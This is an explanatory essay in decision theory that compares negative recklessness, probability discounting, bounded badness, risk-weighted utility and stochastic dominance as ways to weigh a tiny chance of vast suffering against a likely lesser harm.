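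The thesis contains a numerical slip. The chance falls by only 0.01% per trade over 10,000 trades. Beckstead gives the final chance as about one in 20,000, but 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A person with a 37% chance of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years hardly seems reckless. Beckstead's figure would be right for a fall of 0.1% per trade, which the later versions use.

Beckstead and Thomas's September 2020 draft defines a slight fall in probability as a fixed percentage, while the article in *Noûs* uses the more general idea of closeness. The draft is also more explicit about harms, formally defining negative recklessness and negative timidity, which the article describes informally in two paragraphs.

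### The same chain with years of suffering

Suppose someone faces one year of severe suffering for sure. A 0.999 probability of 10 years seems worse, because it is ten times as much suffering with only one chance in a thousand of escaping it. A 0.999² probability of 100 years seems worse again. If we keep making the suffering ten times longer and its probability 0.1% lower, each prospect seems worse than the one before. After 50,000 steps, the prospect is a chance of less than 10⁻²¹ of suffering for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. Yet this hardly seems worse than a year of suffering for sure, since a person who faces it will almost certainly not suffer at all.

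The devil can also run this chain backwards. He starts with a person who faces only the last prospect. He offers to cut the possible suffering to a tenth of its length if they accept a chance of it that is about 0.1% higher. Each offer looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades, a person who was almost certain to be spared will suffer for a year.

To define the versions for harms, one exchanges good with bad and better with worse:

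- *Negative timidity*: however strict the standard of closeness, there are a finite harm *x* and two close-together positive probabilities, *p* and a slightly lower *q*, for which no finite harm *y* is large enough to make *x* with probability *p* better than *y* with probability *q*.
- *Negative recklessness*: given any finite harm *x* and any positive probability *p*, some finite harm *y* is so large that *y* with probability *p* is worse than *x* for sure.

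The proof also works for harms. If a theory is not negatively timid, a prospect always becomes worse when the probability of harm falls slightly and the harm grows enough. Repeating this step gives a chain of prospects, each worse than the one before, that can reach any positive probability, however small. By transitivity, the last prospect is worse than the first, so the theory is negatively reckless.

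The names can mislead, because a negatively reckless person is extremely cautious about catastrophes. In the 2020 draft's example, such a person would rather accept 1,000 certain years of suffering than run a one-in-a-trillion risk of a far longer period. If every year is equally bad, expected value theory implies the same choice once that period exceeds 10¹⁵ years. A negatively timid person sometimes refuses the devil's offer to shorten the suffering, by however much, because the offer would also make it slightly more likely. Beckstead's thesis describes the timid choice the wrong way round, as passing up a slightly better chance of avoiding misery when the misery would last much longer, a refusal most people would think sensible.

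People often make mild trades of this kind. *On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell 2023) describes Kayla, whose cough is probably an allergy but could be COVID-19. She misses her mother's birthday to avoid the risk of infecting her grandfather. Her mother's disappointment is certain and the infection is unlikely, but staying away still seems reasonable. Negative recklessness, which Russell calls Negative Fanaticism, extends this reasoning to every probability above zero.

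Russell thinks recklessness about benefits and recklessness about harms naturally go together, though logic doesn't require it. Someone who maximises expected value might believe that there is a limit to how good extra happiness can be but no limit to how bad extra suffering can be. They would then be timid about happiness and negatively reckless about suffering. So someone most concerned with s-risks need not accept the devil's original deals, because the argument for prioritising a tiny chance of vast suffering depends only on recklessness about harms.

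### What follows for act B

In the opening case, act A leaves a one-in-a-billion chance of the vast harm, and act B leaves a 0.9 chance of 1,000 years of suffering. Negative recklessness implies that B is better whenever the vast harm is large enough. Under negative recklessness, some finite harm *y* is so bad that a one-in-a-billion chance of it is worse than 1,000 years of suffering for sure. A 0.9 chance of 1,000 years is no worse than 1,000 years for sure, because the suffering might not happen. By transitivity, the one-in-a-billion chance of *y* is worse than the 0.9 chance of 1,000 years. If the vast harm is at least as bad as *y*, the person should choose B.

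The definition does not specify how large *y* has to be, so it does not settle whether 10¹⁵ years is enough. That depends on how much longer the suffering must become to make up for each slight fall in probability. Lowering the probability from 0.9 to one in a billion takes 20,608 steps of at most 0.1% each. The table shows how long the vast harm would have to last for a chain starting from 1,000 years to favour B.

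| Increase in length that outweighs each 0.1% fall in probability | Length of the vast harm at the end of the chain |
|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10²⁰⁶¹¹ years |
| 1% | about 10⁹² years |
| 0.13% | about 4 × 10¹⁴ years |

Only the last of these figures is below 10¹⁵. Under expected value theory, an increase of slightly more than 0.1% is enough, which is why the threshold could be as low as 900 billion years. So a person can reject negative timidity and still choose A in the opening case, as long as they think small falls in probability count for more than expected value theory allows. But if their rankings are transitive, they cannot keep choosing A no matter how large the vast harm becomes.

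A person who would always choose A must therefore be negatively timid or give up transitivity. If they keep transitivity, they must hold that, at some probability between 0.9 and one in a billion, a slight fall in the probability of suffering outweighs any increase in its amount.

For many sources of value, Beckstead and Thomas find negative timidity and negative recklessness roughly as counterintuitive as the original versions, but they think their arguments count especially heavily against negative timidity. The most natural explanation of timidity is that payoffs approach a limit in value. A limit has some appeal for happy years, which might become boring, but extra years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad. It has even less appeal when the suffering is spread over many beings, because the last to suffer has not had time to get used to it. Beckstead and Thomas also find that negative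 timidity goes with an extreme willingness to take risks when outcomes are very bad. They still do not endorse negative recklessness, which has other serious problems, including an obsession with infinite harms.

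## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

One simple way to be timid is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero, like the person who stops after the devil's first 13,808 trades. In the opening case, if one in a billion is below the threshold, the vast harm doesn't count and act A is better.

### From Bernoulli to Monton

In a letter of 1714, the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities in response to what is now called the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if this takes *n* tosses. The expected prize is (½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Someone who maximises expected money would therefore pay any finite price to play, although half of all games pay only $2. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, quotes Bernoulli as saying that cases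 with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". With a threshold of one in 10,000, only games of up to 13 tosses count, and playing is worth about $13.

One could instead say that extra money matters less and less to a person who already has a lot of it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, recounts a case Monton uses to block this reply. Someone with 1,000 days left to live can stake 999 of them on a version of the game that pays in days and ends after at most 999 tosses. The expected prize is also 999 days, so if every day is equally valuable, expected value theory permits the stake. But the player has a 7/8 chance of being left with fewer than ten days.

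Nicholas J. J. Smith had revived Bernoulli's idea five years before Monton, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), for a more technical reason. In the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game, gains and losses alternate so that the expected value depends on the order in which one adds them up. Ignoring the least likely outcomes gives the game a single value. According to Kosonen, Smith says only that people may ignore small probabilities, whereas Monton says they should. Smith also allows the threshold to differ between situations, and when a prospect has finitely many outcomes, the threshold can be low enough that none of them is ignored. The prospects in the opening case have two outcomes each, so Smith's view gives little support for choosing act A.

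Kosonen also collects the thresholds that people have proposed, including those of the eighteenth-century French scholars Buffon and Condorcet.

| Proposer | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, which reasonable people ignore |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37, which keeps nobody awake |
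| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row |

Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times as high as Monton's. The vast harm in the opening case has a probability of one in a billion, which is far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but two million times Monton's. Someone who adopted Monton's threshold and otherwise maximised expected value would therefore choose act B, but would refuse Bostrom's mugger, whose chance of delivering is one in 10 quadrillion. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a defence of discounting on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers even one in 100,000 implausibly high for a threshold, which would rule out Buffon's.

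### Naive discounting

The simplest version of the view is naive discounting. A person removes every outcome whose own probability is below the threshold, divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1, and then compares expected values as usual.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold fails when every outcome is improbable. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some large number *N* and pays that many dollars. If *N* is a million and the threshold is one in a million, every result has a probability just below the threshold, so all of them are ignored. Yet the player can lose at most a dollar and wins about $500,000 on average. A lower threshold would fix the problem for this game, but not for the prospect Beckstead and Thomas describe, of living for a random length of time between zero and one year, because each exact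 length has probability zero.

Pruss considers a more charitable reading, on which people discount unlikely possibilities only until their total probability reaches the threshold. But this does not settle which possibilities to discount first. The game looks better than it is if people start with the smallest prizes, and worse if they start with the largest.

Naive discounting's verdict also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Barrington calls this partition-sensitivity and illustrates it with two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile and have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning, and the threshold is 0.003. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people in it. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people or one with 101. Boris must not fire,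 because 0.004 is above the threshold, but Doris may, because each of her two possible disasters has a probability of only 0.002. One could ignore any disaster, however probable, by dividing it into enough versions.

Kosonen suggests counting two outcomes as the same if they are equally good. This merges Doris's two disasters into one if any killing of civilians is infinitely bad, but not if the harms are finite and 101 deaths are worse than 99. One could also lower the threshold whenever outcomes are described more finely. Barrington answers this reply with a third commander, Morris, whose missile has slightly less than a 0.003 chance of malfunctioning. That is below the threshold, so Morris is permitted to fire. Now suppose that Morris will also win one of a great many prizes if the test succeeds. The probability of each successful outcome is then below the threshold too. If we lower the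 threshold far enough to count those outcomes, we also have to count the malfunction, and Morris may no longer be permitted to fire, even though the only change is that he will win a prize if the test succeeds.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* instead proposes pooling similar outcomes until each pool is probable enough to count. The post limits how much the payoffs in a pool may differ, because otherwise a tiny chance of an enormous payoff could count once pooled with an equally tiny chance of a small one. It concedes that, with a threshold of one in a million, this method fails for a prospect with two million equally likely payoffs, each a hundred times the one before.

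Another defect appears even with very few outcomes. The prospects below adapt an example of Kosonen's to harms, with a threshold of 0.03.

| | Probability of no suffering | Probability of 10 years | Probability of 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prospect | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Second prospect | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The two prospects can be set up to differ only in that the second has a 1% chance of 100 years of suffering where the first has a 1% chance of 10 years. Naive discounting removes the 100-year outcomes from both. The first prospect then has an expected 0.50/0.99 × 10 = 5.05 years of suffering, and the second has 0.49/0.98 × 10 = 5. The second therefore counts as better, although it never turns out better than the first and may turn out much worse. Monton proposes adding a dominance principle to deal with such cases, but that is not enough to fix a method that can rank a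 prospect higher when one of its harms is made ten times as bad.

Ignoring unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes can produce cyclic preferences. In Kosonen's example, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100 at random, and a person ignores states with a probability below 0.02. Ticket A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2, ticket B always pays $10, and ticket C pays $1,000 on a 1 and $1 otherwise. The person compares the tickets in pairs, grouping numbers into one state if each ticket pays the same on all of them. They prefer A to B because A has a 0.02 chance of paying $1,000, which is just high enough to count, and B to C because they ignore C's 0.01 chance of paying $1,000. But they prefer C to A, because 1 and 2 are now separate states, both too unlikely to count, and C pays a dollar more on every other number.

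### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas avoid these problems with tail discounting, which first orders a prospect's payoffs from worst to best. A payoff is in the left tail if the probability of getting it or a worse one is less than a threshold ε, and in the right tail if the probability of getting it or a better one is less than ε. Payoffs in either tail are extreme, and the others are normal. Tail discounting ranks prospects by their expected value conditional on getting a normal payoff, and breaks ties by their expected value conditional on getting an extreme one.

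The rule now uses the probability of getting a given payoff or a more extreme one, so describing the outcomes more finely makes little difference. Doris's chance of killing 101 people is 0.002, which is in the left tail. But her chance of killing 99 or more is 0.004, so 99 deaths is a normal payoff and she can no longer ignore the danger. In the example with 10 and 100 years of suffering, the two prospects tie once the tails are removed, and the tie-breaker correctly ranks the second one as worse.

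Tail discounting is also an extreme form of risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed to allow for different attitudes to risk. The theory uses an increasing function *r*, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1, to transform probabilities. The value of a prospect is the sum, over its payoffs *x*, of

[*r*(probability of *x* or better) − *r*(probability of better than *x*)] × *u*(*x*)

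where *u*(*x*) is the utility of the payoff. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the expression in square brackets is just the probability of *x*, and the sum is ordinary expected utility. To get tail discounting, Beckstead and Thomas make *r* almost flat at both ends:

- *r*(*p*) = *p*ι when *p* is at most ε
- *r*(*p*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ι when *p* is at least 1 − ε
- *r*(*p*) rises in a straight line in between

Here ι is an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number, so the best and worst slices of the prospect, each of probability ε, have only infinitesimal weight. This version also handles a payoff that straddles the edge of a tail, by putting only part of its probability in the tail. Tail discounting satisfies the most important axioms of risk-weighted theory, so some of the arguments for that theory also support tail discounting.

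### A thousand possible disasters

Suppose that at most one of a thousand disasters will happen, and that each has a probability of one in a million. The mildest would cause a million years of suffering, the next would cause two million, and so on up to a billion. The probability that none will happen is 0.999. Let the threshold be one in 100,000.

| Method | Disasters that count | Expected years of suffering |
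|---|---|---|
| Expected value theory | All 1,000 | 500,500 |
| Naive discounting | None | 0 |
| Tail discounting | The mildest 990 | About 490,555 |

Each disaster has only a tenth of the threshold probability, so naive discounting drops all of them. A person who reasoned this way would rather prevent a single certain year of suffering than remove all thousand risks. If they treated the disasters as one event with a probability of one in a thousand, they would count the risk in full.

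Tail discounting drops only the ten worst disasters, whose combined probability is exactly one in 100,000. (Strictly, the definition by tails drops only nine, because the chance of the tenth-worst disaster or a worse one equals the threshold rather than falling below it. The version with the function *r* drops all ten.) At the best end, tail discounting removes part of the 0.999 chance of no disaster. This leaves 98% of the expected harm in the calculation.

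The result is so close to that of expected value theory because the disasters get worse at a steady rate. If each were twice as bad as the one before, the worst ten would account for 99.9% of the expected harm, and tail discounting would ignore nearly all of it. If there were only one disaster, with a probability of one in a million, tail discounting would ignore it however bad it was, except to break ties.

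Whether tail discounting ignores a disaster also depends on the prospect's other possible outcomes. Kosonen notes that it favours paying Pascal's mugger if there is already a large enough chance, for some unrelated reason, of an outcome at least as good as the one the mugger promises. Likewise, a harm counts if the total probability of everything at least as bad is above the threshold. Someone who wants to ignore one pathway to an s-risk therefore has to consider all the others too.

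### Where to put the threshold

Tail discounting still needs a threshold, and the proposals in the table above give little reason to think there is a right one. Monton accepts that there is no single correct threshold and leaves the choice to each person, within reason. Kosonen observes that this may be acceptable for people's own preferences but seems less so in ethics, where the question is which prospects are better. The objection is especially strong when other people bear the harm. Two people could agree on every fact in the opening case and on how bad suffering is, yet choose different acts because one of them happens to be comfortable ignoring a one-in-a-billion chance.

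Beckstead and Thomas mention that the threshold might be vague, as Barrett also suggests. This makes the view less arbitrary, because nobody has to believe that 1 in 144,768 is special. But it leaves people without guidance when a probability falls in the vague range, even though they still have to choose.

A more radical reply is to stop using probability to decide what to ignore. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (a different philosopher from Nicholas J. J. Smith) proposes that people may ignore a risk if the outcome would be sufficiently abnormal. This is attractive when a mugger claims to have magic powers. It seems less useful for a fair lottery with a billion tickets, where some ticket has to win and no particular ticket's winning would be abnormal.

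Even a precise and well-motivated threshold would not rule out every long shot. Suppose the threshold is 0.00001 and there is no limit to how good or bad payoffs can be. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, on this view, any sure payoff, however good, is worse than a 0.000011 chance of some larger finite one. Likewise, a person should let a terrible harm happen for certain to remove a 0.000011 chance of a sufficiently worse one. Anyone who finds this trade absurd at a probability of 0.00001 is unlikely to find it sensible when the probability is only slightly higher.

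Lowering the threshold lets even smaller probabilities count, and raising it means ignoring dangers that people sensibly guard against. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses driving, which carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death for every 500 miles. Under Buffon's threshold, nobody would have a reason to wear a seatbelt on any single trip. The post's reply is that people should consider all their trips together, since the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about one in a hundred. Monton also thinks people should evaluate similar choices together.

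That is a good answer for seatbelts, but a related difficulty arises when a risk is spread over many people. Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air during a celebration. The noise gives everybody a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, so the shot seems better for each of them. But in a large enough crowd, the bullet will probably hit someone. Discounting gives the right answer here only if one applies it to the total harm before considering each person's share.

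### Just above and just below

The sharpest objection to tail discounting is that it implies what Beckstead and Thomas call threshold timidity: a finite benefit with a probability below the threshold is never better than another finite benefit with a probability above it, however much their sizes differ and however close the probabilities are. In their example, a prospect that creates 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability one trillionth of a percent below the threshold is no better than a prospect that creates a single life with a probability two trillionths of a percent higher.

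The version for harms is worse. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.0000099 chance of 10⁸⁰ years of suffering counts as better than a 0.0000101 chance of one day. On this view, a person should accept an astronomically larger harm to reduce the probability of suffering by 0.0000002. Beckstead and Thomas think this is untenable. Most people who would choose act A probably don't want to go this far, since in the opening case they are comparing a probability of one in a billion with one of 0.9.

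*Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts the result for benefits and calls it "more of a feature than a bug", because a worthless chance should lose to one with some value. The post adds that Monton lets the weight of a probability fall smoothly to zero, so that chances just above the threshold are worth almost nothing. Smoothing helps when the payoffs have a fixed size. But it still gives some weight to a chance of a day of suffering just above the threshold and none to a chance of 10⁸⁰ years just below it. And if harms can be arbitrarily large, a large enough harm makes up for any positive weight, so long shots just above the threshold can again outweigh likely lesser harms.

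Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that every procedure for choosing which probabilities to ignore has problems. Any precise procedure, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts much like those of recklessness or to cyclic preferences. Allowing the threshold to change with the context does not help.

### A small risk and a much smaller one

Once a person ignores an outcome, it no longer matters how unlikely or how bad it is. Barrington describes a doctor who has an absolute duty not to kill patients but may ignore risks below one in 500,000. Each dose of a vaccine has a one-in-100-million chance of being defective and killing the patient. The doctor has mixed a chemical into one dose, which turned it pink and made it a hundred times as dangerous. Its risk of one in a million is still below the threshold, so naive discounting treats the pink dose and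 an ordinary dose as equally good.

A defender could move the threshold to one in 50 million, so that only the pink dose counts as dangerous. Barrington then adds a blue vaccine with a risk of one in a billion. To make the blue dose better than the original, the threshold has to fall below one in 100 million. Giving the original dose then violates the doctor's duty, as giving the pink one does, and giving no vaccine is better than giving either. Before the blue dose was added, the doctor preferred the original to both the pink dose and no vaccine, and adding an option should not change how a person ranks the others.

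Tail discounting does better here, because its tie-breaker favours the original dose over the pink one without moving the threshold. But the tie-breaker only works for exact ties. If the pink dose stung slightly less, tail discounting would imply that the doctor should use it and accept a hundred times the risk of killing the patient. The severity of an outcome below the threshold also matters only in ties. Barrington imagines a car that would set off all the world's nuclear weapons if it hit someone. If the chance of hitting someone is below the threshold, tail discounting favours an ordinary car when all else is equal, but it favours the nuclear one if the driver would get to work a minute earlier in it.

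### Kosonen's money pumps

A money pump is a series of offers that leads a person to lose money for nothing, even though each choice fits their preferences. Kosonen describes two money pumps that work against people who ignore small probabilities, first in the 2022 thesis and then in *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024).

The first exploits the jump at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a person has a ticket that will almost certainly turn into a one-in-a-million chance of something very good. There is a slight chance that it will turn into nothing instead, so the overall probability of the prize is just below the threshold and the ticket is practically worthless to its owner. The owner will therefore pay a fixed amount to swap it for an immediate one-in-a-million chance. The seller keeps the money and almost certainly gives up nothing, because the original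 ticket would almost certainly have turned into the same chance anyway. The seller can make this as close to a sure loss for the owner as they like, though never quite certain.

Kosonen's second pump exploits a violation of independence. Under this axiom of expected utility theory, if A is better than B, a chance of A is better than the same chance of B when the two prospects are otherwise the same. Suppose the threshold for tail discounting is 0.01 and an event has a probability of 0.02. A person has a contract that pays $1 if the event does not happen. If it does happen, a coin toss decides whether the person wins $1 or loses $1,000,000.

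1. The overall chance of losing $1,000,000 is 0.01, so tail discounting ignores it and values the contract at $1.
2. A similar contract without the coin toss pays $1 with probability 0.98 and otherwise nothing. Tail discounting values it at about 99 cents, so the person prefers the contract with the coin toss.
3. An exploiter plans to offer to cancel the toss if the event happens. The chance of losing $1,000,000 would by then be one half, so the person would accept.
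4. The person foresees this. Since the offer would in effect replace a $1 contract with a 99-cent one, they pay half a cent now to make sure that they never receive it.

They could have kept the original contract for free by simply refusing the offer when it came.

One way to avoid paying is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. A resolute person plans to refuse the later offer. But if the event happens, they have to take an even chance of losing $1,000,000 or gaining $1 when they could have avoided it. Kosonen considers this unreasonable even for someone who believes in keeping to plans. The loss could be any size, and with slightly different numbers it could be almost certain once the event has happened.

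It is unclear how much the exploitation itself should count against discounting. Kosonen notes that people with unbounded utilities are also vulnerable to money pumps, though more complicated ones, so someone who maximises expected value and sees no limit to how bad suffering can be is in a similar position. But the preference behind the second pump is troubling even if no exploiter exists. If the possible loss were suffering instead of money, tail discounting would still favour committing to the coin toss in advance for an extra 0.01 chance of a dollar, however much suffering was at stake.

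## Limits on badness, attitudes to risk, and stochastic dominance

A person can also choose act A without setting a probability threshold. They might hold that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, or appeal to their attitude to risk. Or they might hold that rationality requires less than expected value theory does, so that both acts are permissible when a probability is small enough.

### A limit on how bad things can be

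Expected value theory allows ten times as much suffering to be less than ten times as bad. If badness has a limit, more suffering is always worse, but beyond some point it is hardly any worse. Under expected value theory, negative timidity is equivalent to badness having such a limit. Let *b*(*x*) be the badness of a harm *x*, so that *x* with probability *p* has an expected badness of *p* × *b*(*x*).

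1. Suppose that negative timidity is true. Then there are a harm *x*, a probability *p* and a slightly lower probability *q* such that, for every harm *y*, *q* × *b*(*y*) is no more than *p* × *b*(*x*). Dividing by *q*, no harm is more than *p*/*q* times as bad as *x*. Badness therefore has a limit.
2. Suppose instead that badness has a limit, and let *L* be the lowest one. Take any standard of closeness and any two close probabilities, *p* and a slightly lower *q*. Since *q*/*p* is less than 1, some harm *x* has a badness of at least (*q*/*p*) × *L*. Then *p* × *b*(*x*) is at least *q* × *L*, and no harm with probability *q* can be worse than that. Negative timidity is therefore true.

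For example, if a harm is already 99.95% as bad as anything could be, making it larger can add only about 0.05% to its badness, which is not enough to make up for a 0.1% fall in its probability.

To see what a limit does to the opening case, suppose that *n* years of severe suffering have a value of

−*n* / (*n* + 10¹⁰)

No amount of suffering has a value as low as −1. A thousand years of suffering for sure has a value of about −10⁻⁷, while a one-in-a-billion chance of any harm, however large, is never worse than −10⁻⁹. The sure harm is therefore at least a hundred times as bad. In the opening case the likely harm has a probability of only 0.9, but A is still better, because the prospect it leaves is about one-ninetieth as bad.

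The result changes if the likely harm is a single year. A sure year has a value of about −10⁻¹⁰, so a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁵ years is about ten times as bad. A one-in-a-billion chance of about 1.1 billion years would already be worse than the sure year, compared with a threshold of one billion if every year counted equally. A limit on badness therefore still counts tiny chances but restricts which harms they can outweigh.

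| Harm that is certain | Its value | Probability below which no harm can outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about −10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 years | about −10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 billion years | −½ | 1 in 2 |

The last row is hard to accept. It implies that a 49% chance of 10⁸⁰ years of suffering is better than ten billion years for sure. Ten billion years is only a little more than one year of suffering for each person now alive, yet on this function nothing could be more than twice as bad.

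One could replace 10¹⁰ with a larger number, so that badness levels off later. But if the number is above about 900 billion, a large enough harm with a one-in-a-billion chance will again outweigh the likely one. So if someone uses a function of this form and wants to choose A however large the vast harm is, they must think that about 110 years of severe suffering for everyone now alive would be at least half as bad as anything could be. Choosing the number is no less arbitrary than choosing a threshold.

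Beckstead and Thomas doubt that further years of a bad life matter less. They also point out that many popular theories of value set no limit of this kind. Utilitarians naturally hold that improving *n* lives by a given amount is *n* times as good as improving one. Giving priority to the badly off, or also caring about equality, does not by itself limit value either. So a person would have to adopt the limit for its own sake, or because it avoids recklessness.

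A limit on badness does not completely rule out large sacrifices for tiny changes in probability. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney observes that people with bounded utilities may still make such sacrifices if the probabilities themselves are not tiny. Using the function above, suppose that 1,000 years of suffering will certainly happen, and that there is also a 0.999 chance of 10²⁰ years more. Preventing the 1,000 years is worth about 10⁻⁷ if the vast harm does not happen and almost nothing if it does, so its expected value is about 10⁻¹⁰. Lowering the chance of the vast harm by one in a billion is worth about 10⁻⁹, ten times as much. In Tarsney's own example, humanity will probably survive and have a very good future, and a person with bounded utilities may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life for sure.

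### Risk seeking about harms

Someone who thinks that suffering has no limit in badness might still appeal to their attitude to risk. Expected utility theory allows this, because utilities need not be proportional to value. On the usual account, a risk-averse person prefers a sure payoff to a gamble with the same expected payoff. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, they would rather save ten lives for sure than toss a coin to save either nine or eleven. A risk-averse person who faces suffering would likewise prefer ten years of it for certain to an even chance of nine or eleven.

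Utility represents that preference only if it falls faster and faster as the suffering grows, which gives great harms more weight. A utility that levels off represents risk seeking, because the person would risk a greater harm for a chance of a smaller one. The table shows how long the vast harm in the opening case must last before B is better.

| Utility of *n* years of suffering | Attitude to risk | Length above which B is better |
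|---|---|---|
| −*n*² | Averse | 30 million years |
| −*n* | Neutral | 900 billion years |
| −√*n* | Seeking | 8.1 × 10²⁰ years |
| −*n* / (*n* + 10¹⁰) | Extremely seeking | None is long enough |

A moderately risk-seeking person would choose A in the opening case, where the vast harm lasts 10¹⁵ years, but would switch to B if it were long enough. Only a utility with a lower limit gives negative timidity, by the same proof as before with utility in place of value. And a utility with a lower limit has strange effects even when no probability is small. Suppose a coin toss decides how much suffering there will be:

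| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First prospect | 10²⁰ years | 2 years |
| Second prospect | 10⁸⁰ years | None |

With the last utility function, the second prospect is better. Going from 10²⁰ years to 10⁸⁰ lowers utility by about 10⁻¹⁰, and avoiding two years on tails raises it by about twice that. Beckstead and Thomas object to negative timidity for this reason, and they describe a similar problem for happy lives. Few people who want to prevent likely harms first would accept an even chance of going from 10²⁰ years of suffering to 10⁸⁰ in order to avoid an even chance of two years of it.

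### Why ordinary risk aversion favours act B

Buchak's risk-weighted theory keeps a person's attitude to risk, which the function *r* represents, separate from how bad they think each outcome is. Take a harm with probability *p*, and the baseline otherwise. The probability of getting the harm or something better is 1, and the probability of getting something better is 1 − *p*. In the formula given earlier for risk-weighted expected utility, the weight of the harm is therefore

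1 − *r*(1 − *p*)

A risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a prospect. If *r*(*q*) = *q*², for example, a worse outcome with probability *p* gets a weight of 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*², or about 2*p* when *p* is small. A one-in-a-billion chance of disaster then counts almost as much as a two-in-a-billion chance would under expected value theory, while the weight on the likely harm rises only from 0.9 to 0.99. If every year of suffering is equally bad, B is now the better act if the vast harm exceeds about 495 billion years, instead of 900 billion.

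Improbable benefits, by contrast, get less weight. A benefit with probability *p* has weight *r*(*p*), here *p*², so a one-in-a-billion chance counts as one in a billion billion. Someone with this risk function would refuse Bostrom's mugger, whose offer would be worth only 10⁻¹⁴ of a happy day, but would have more reason than an expected value maximiser to choose B. Refusing the mugger out of caution is therefore no reason to ignore improbable disasters.

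A risk-seeking person could use *r*(*q*) = 1 − (1 − *q*)² instead. A harm with probability *p* then has weight *p*², and A is better in the opening case. But this person would also prefer an even chance of 3.9 years of suffering to one year for sure, and would still switch to B if the vast harm were longer than 8.1 × 10²⁰ years. Any *r* that is always increasing gives every possible harm a weight above zero. If utility has no lower limit, a harm can therefore be large enough to make up for its small weight.

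Within this framework, a negatively timid view has to put a lower limit on utility or change the risk function so drastically that it becomes something like tail discounting. Beckstead and Thomas note that the risk function already expresses the attitude to risk here, so a limit on utility would not. Such a limit would more naturally be read as a limit on value, which brings back the problem of explaining why further suffering should matter less.

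Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that attitudes to risk should have little influence on moral decisions. Each decision belongs to a longer series, and over the whole series, Zhao argues, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. This is persuasive when good and bad luck can average out, but less so for one-in-a-billion chances. Even after a million independent choices, each with such a chance of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is only about one in a thousand.

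### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to justify maximising expected value in ordinary cases without requiring people to do so when everything depends on a minute probability. The argument starts from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if two conditions hold:

- for every payoff, the first option is at least as likely as the second to give a payoff at least that good
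- for some payoff, it is more likely to do so

Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket does worse if the coin lands heads, because it then pays nothing. But it gives the same chance of at least $1 and a better chance of $2, so it stochastically dominates the first. Hardly anyone thinks it can be rational to choose a dominated option, and both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory rule it out.

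Tarsney proposes that an option is permissible if and only if no other option stochastically dominates it. This answers Duff's problem about infinite payoffs, at least when the finite payoffs are the same, because a 0.1 chance of salvation dominates a 0.01 chance. It also doesn't require anyone to give up a sure finite good for a small chance of salvation. But on its own the proposal seems far too permissive. It even allows a person to prefer a 0.51 chance of saving 10 lives to a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000. In the opening case, neither act dominates the other, because A leaves a lower chance of any suffering and B leaves a lower chance of more than 1,000 years of it.

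### How background uncertainty changes the comparison

Tarsney answers that people do not know how much value the rest of the universe contains. If the total is what matters, this uncertainty affects the probability of every possible result, even though no one's choices change that background value.

Suppose a gamble saves two lives if a coin lands heads and loses one life if it lands tails. Without background uncertainty, it does not dominate doing nothing. With background uncertainty, the gamble raises the total value to any given level if the coin lands heads and the background is less than two lives short of that level. It lowers the total below that level if the coin lands tails and the background is less than one life above it. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching that level unless the probability of the background changes sharply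 over a distance of three lives. If it does so for every level, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

Tarsney illustrates the point with Methuselah, the only being in the universe, who can have 100 happy years for sure or a 0.1 chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Then Tarsney adds a box that will later give Methuselah a random number of further years, happy or unhappy, often in the thousands. Playing safe no longer guarantees him 100 happy years, and the gamble now gives him a better chance of getting at least any given total, so it would be odd to play safe.

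For this to work in general, the probability of extreme background values must not fall off faster than exponentially. Tarsney proves that, under this condition, an option with a higher expected value will dominate its rival if the background uncertainty is great enough. Tarsney also proves that each background has a threshold probability below which no prize, however large, can produce dominance.

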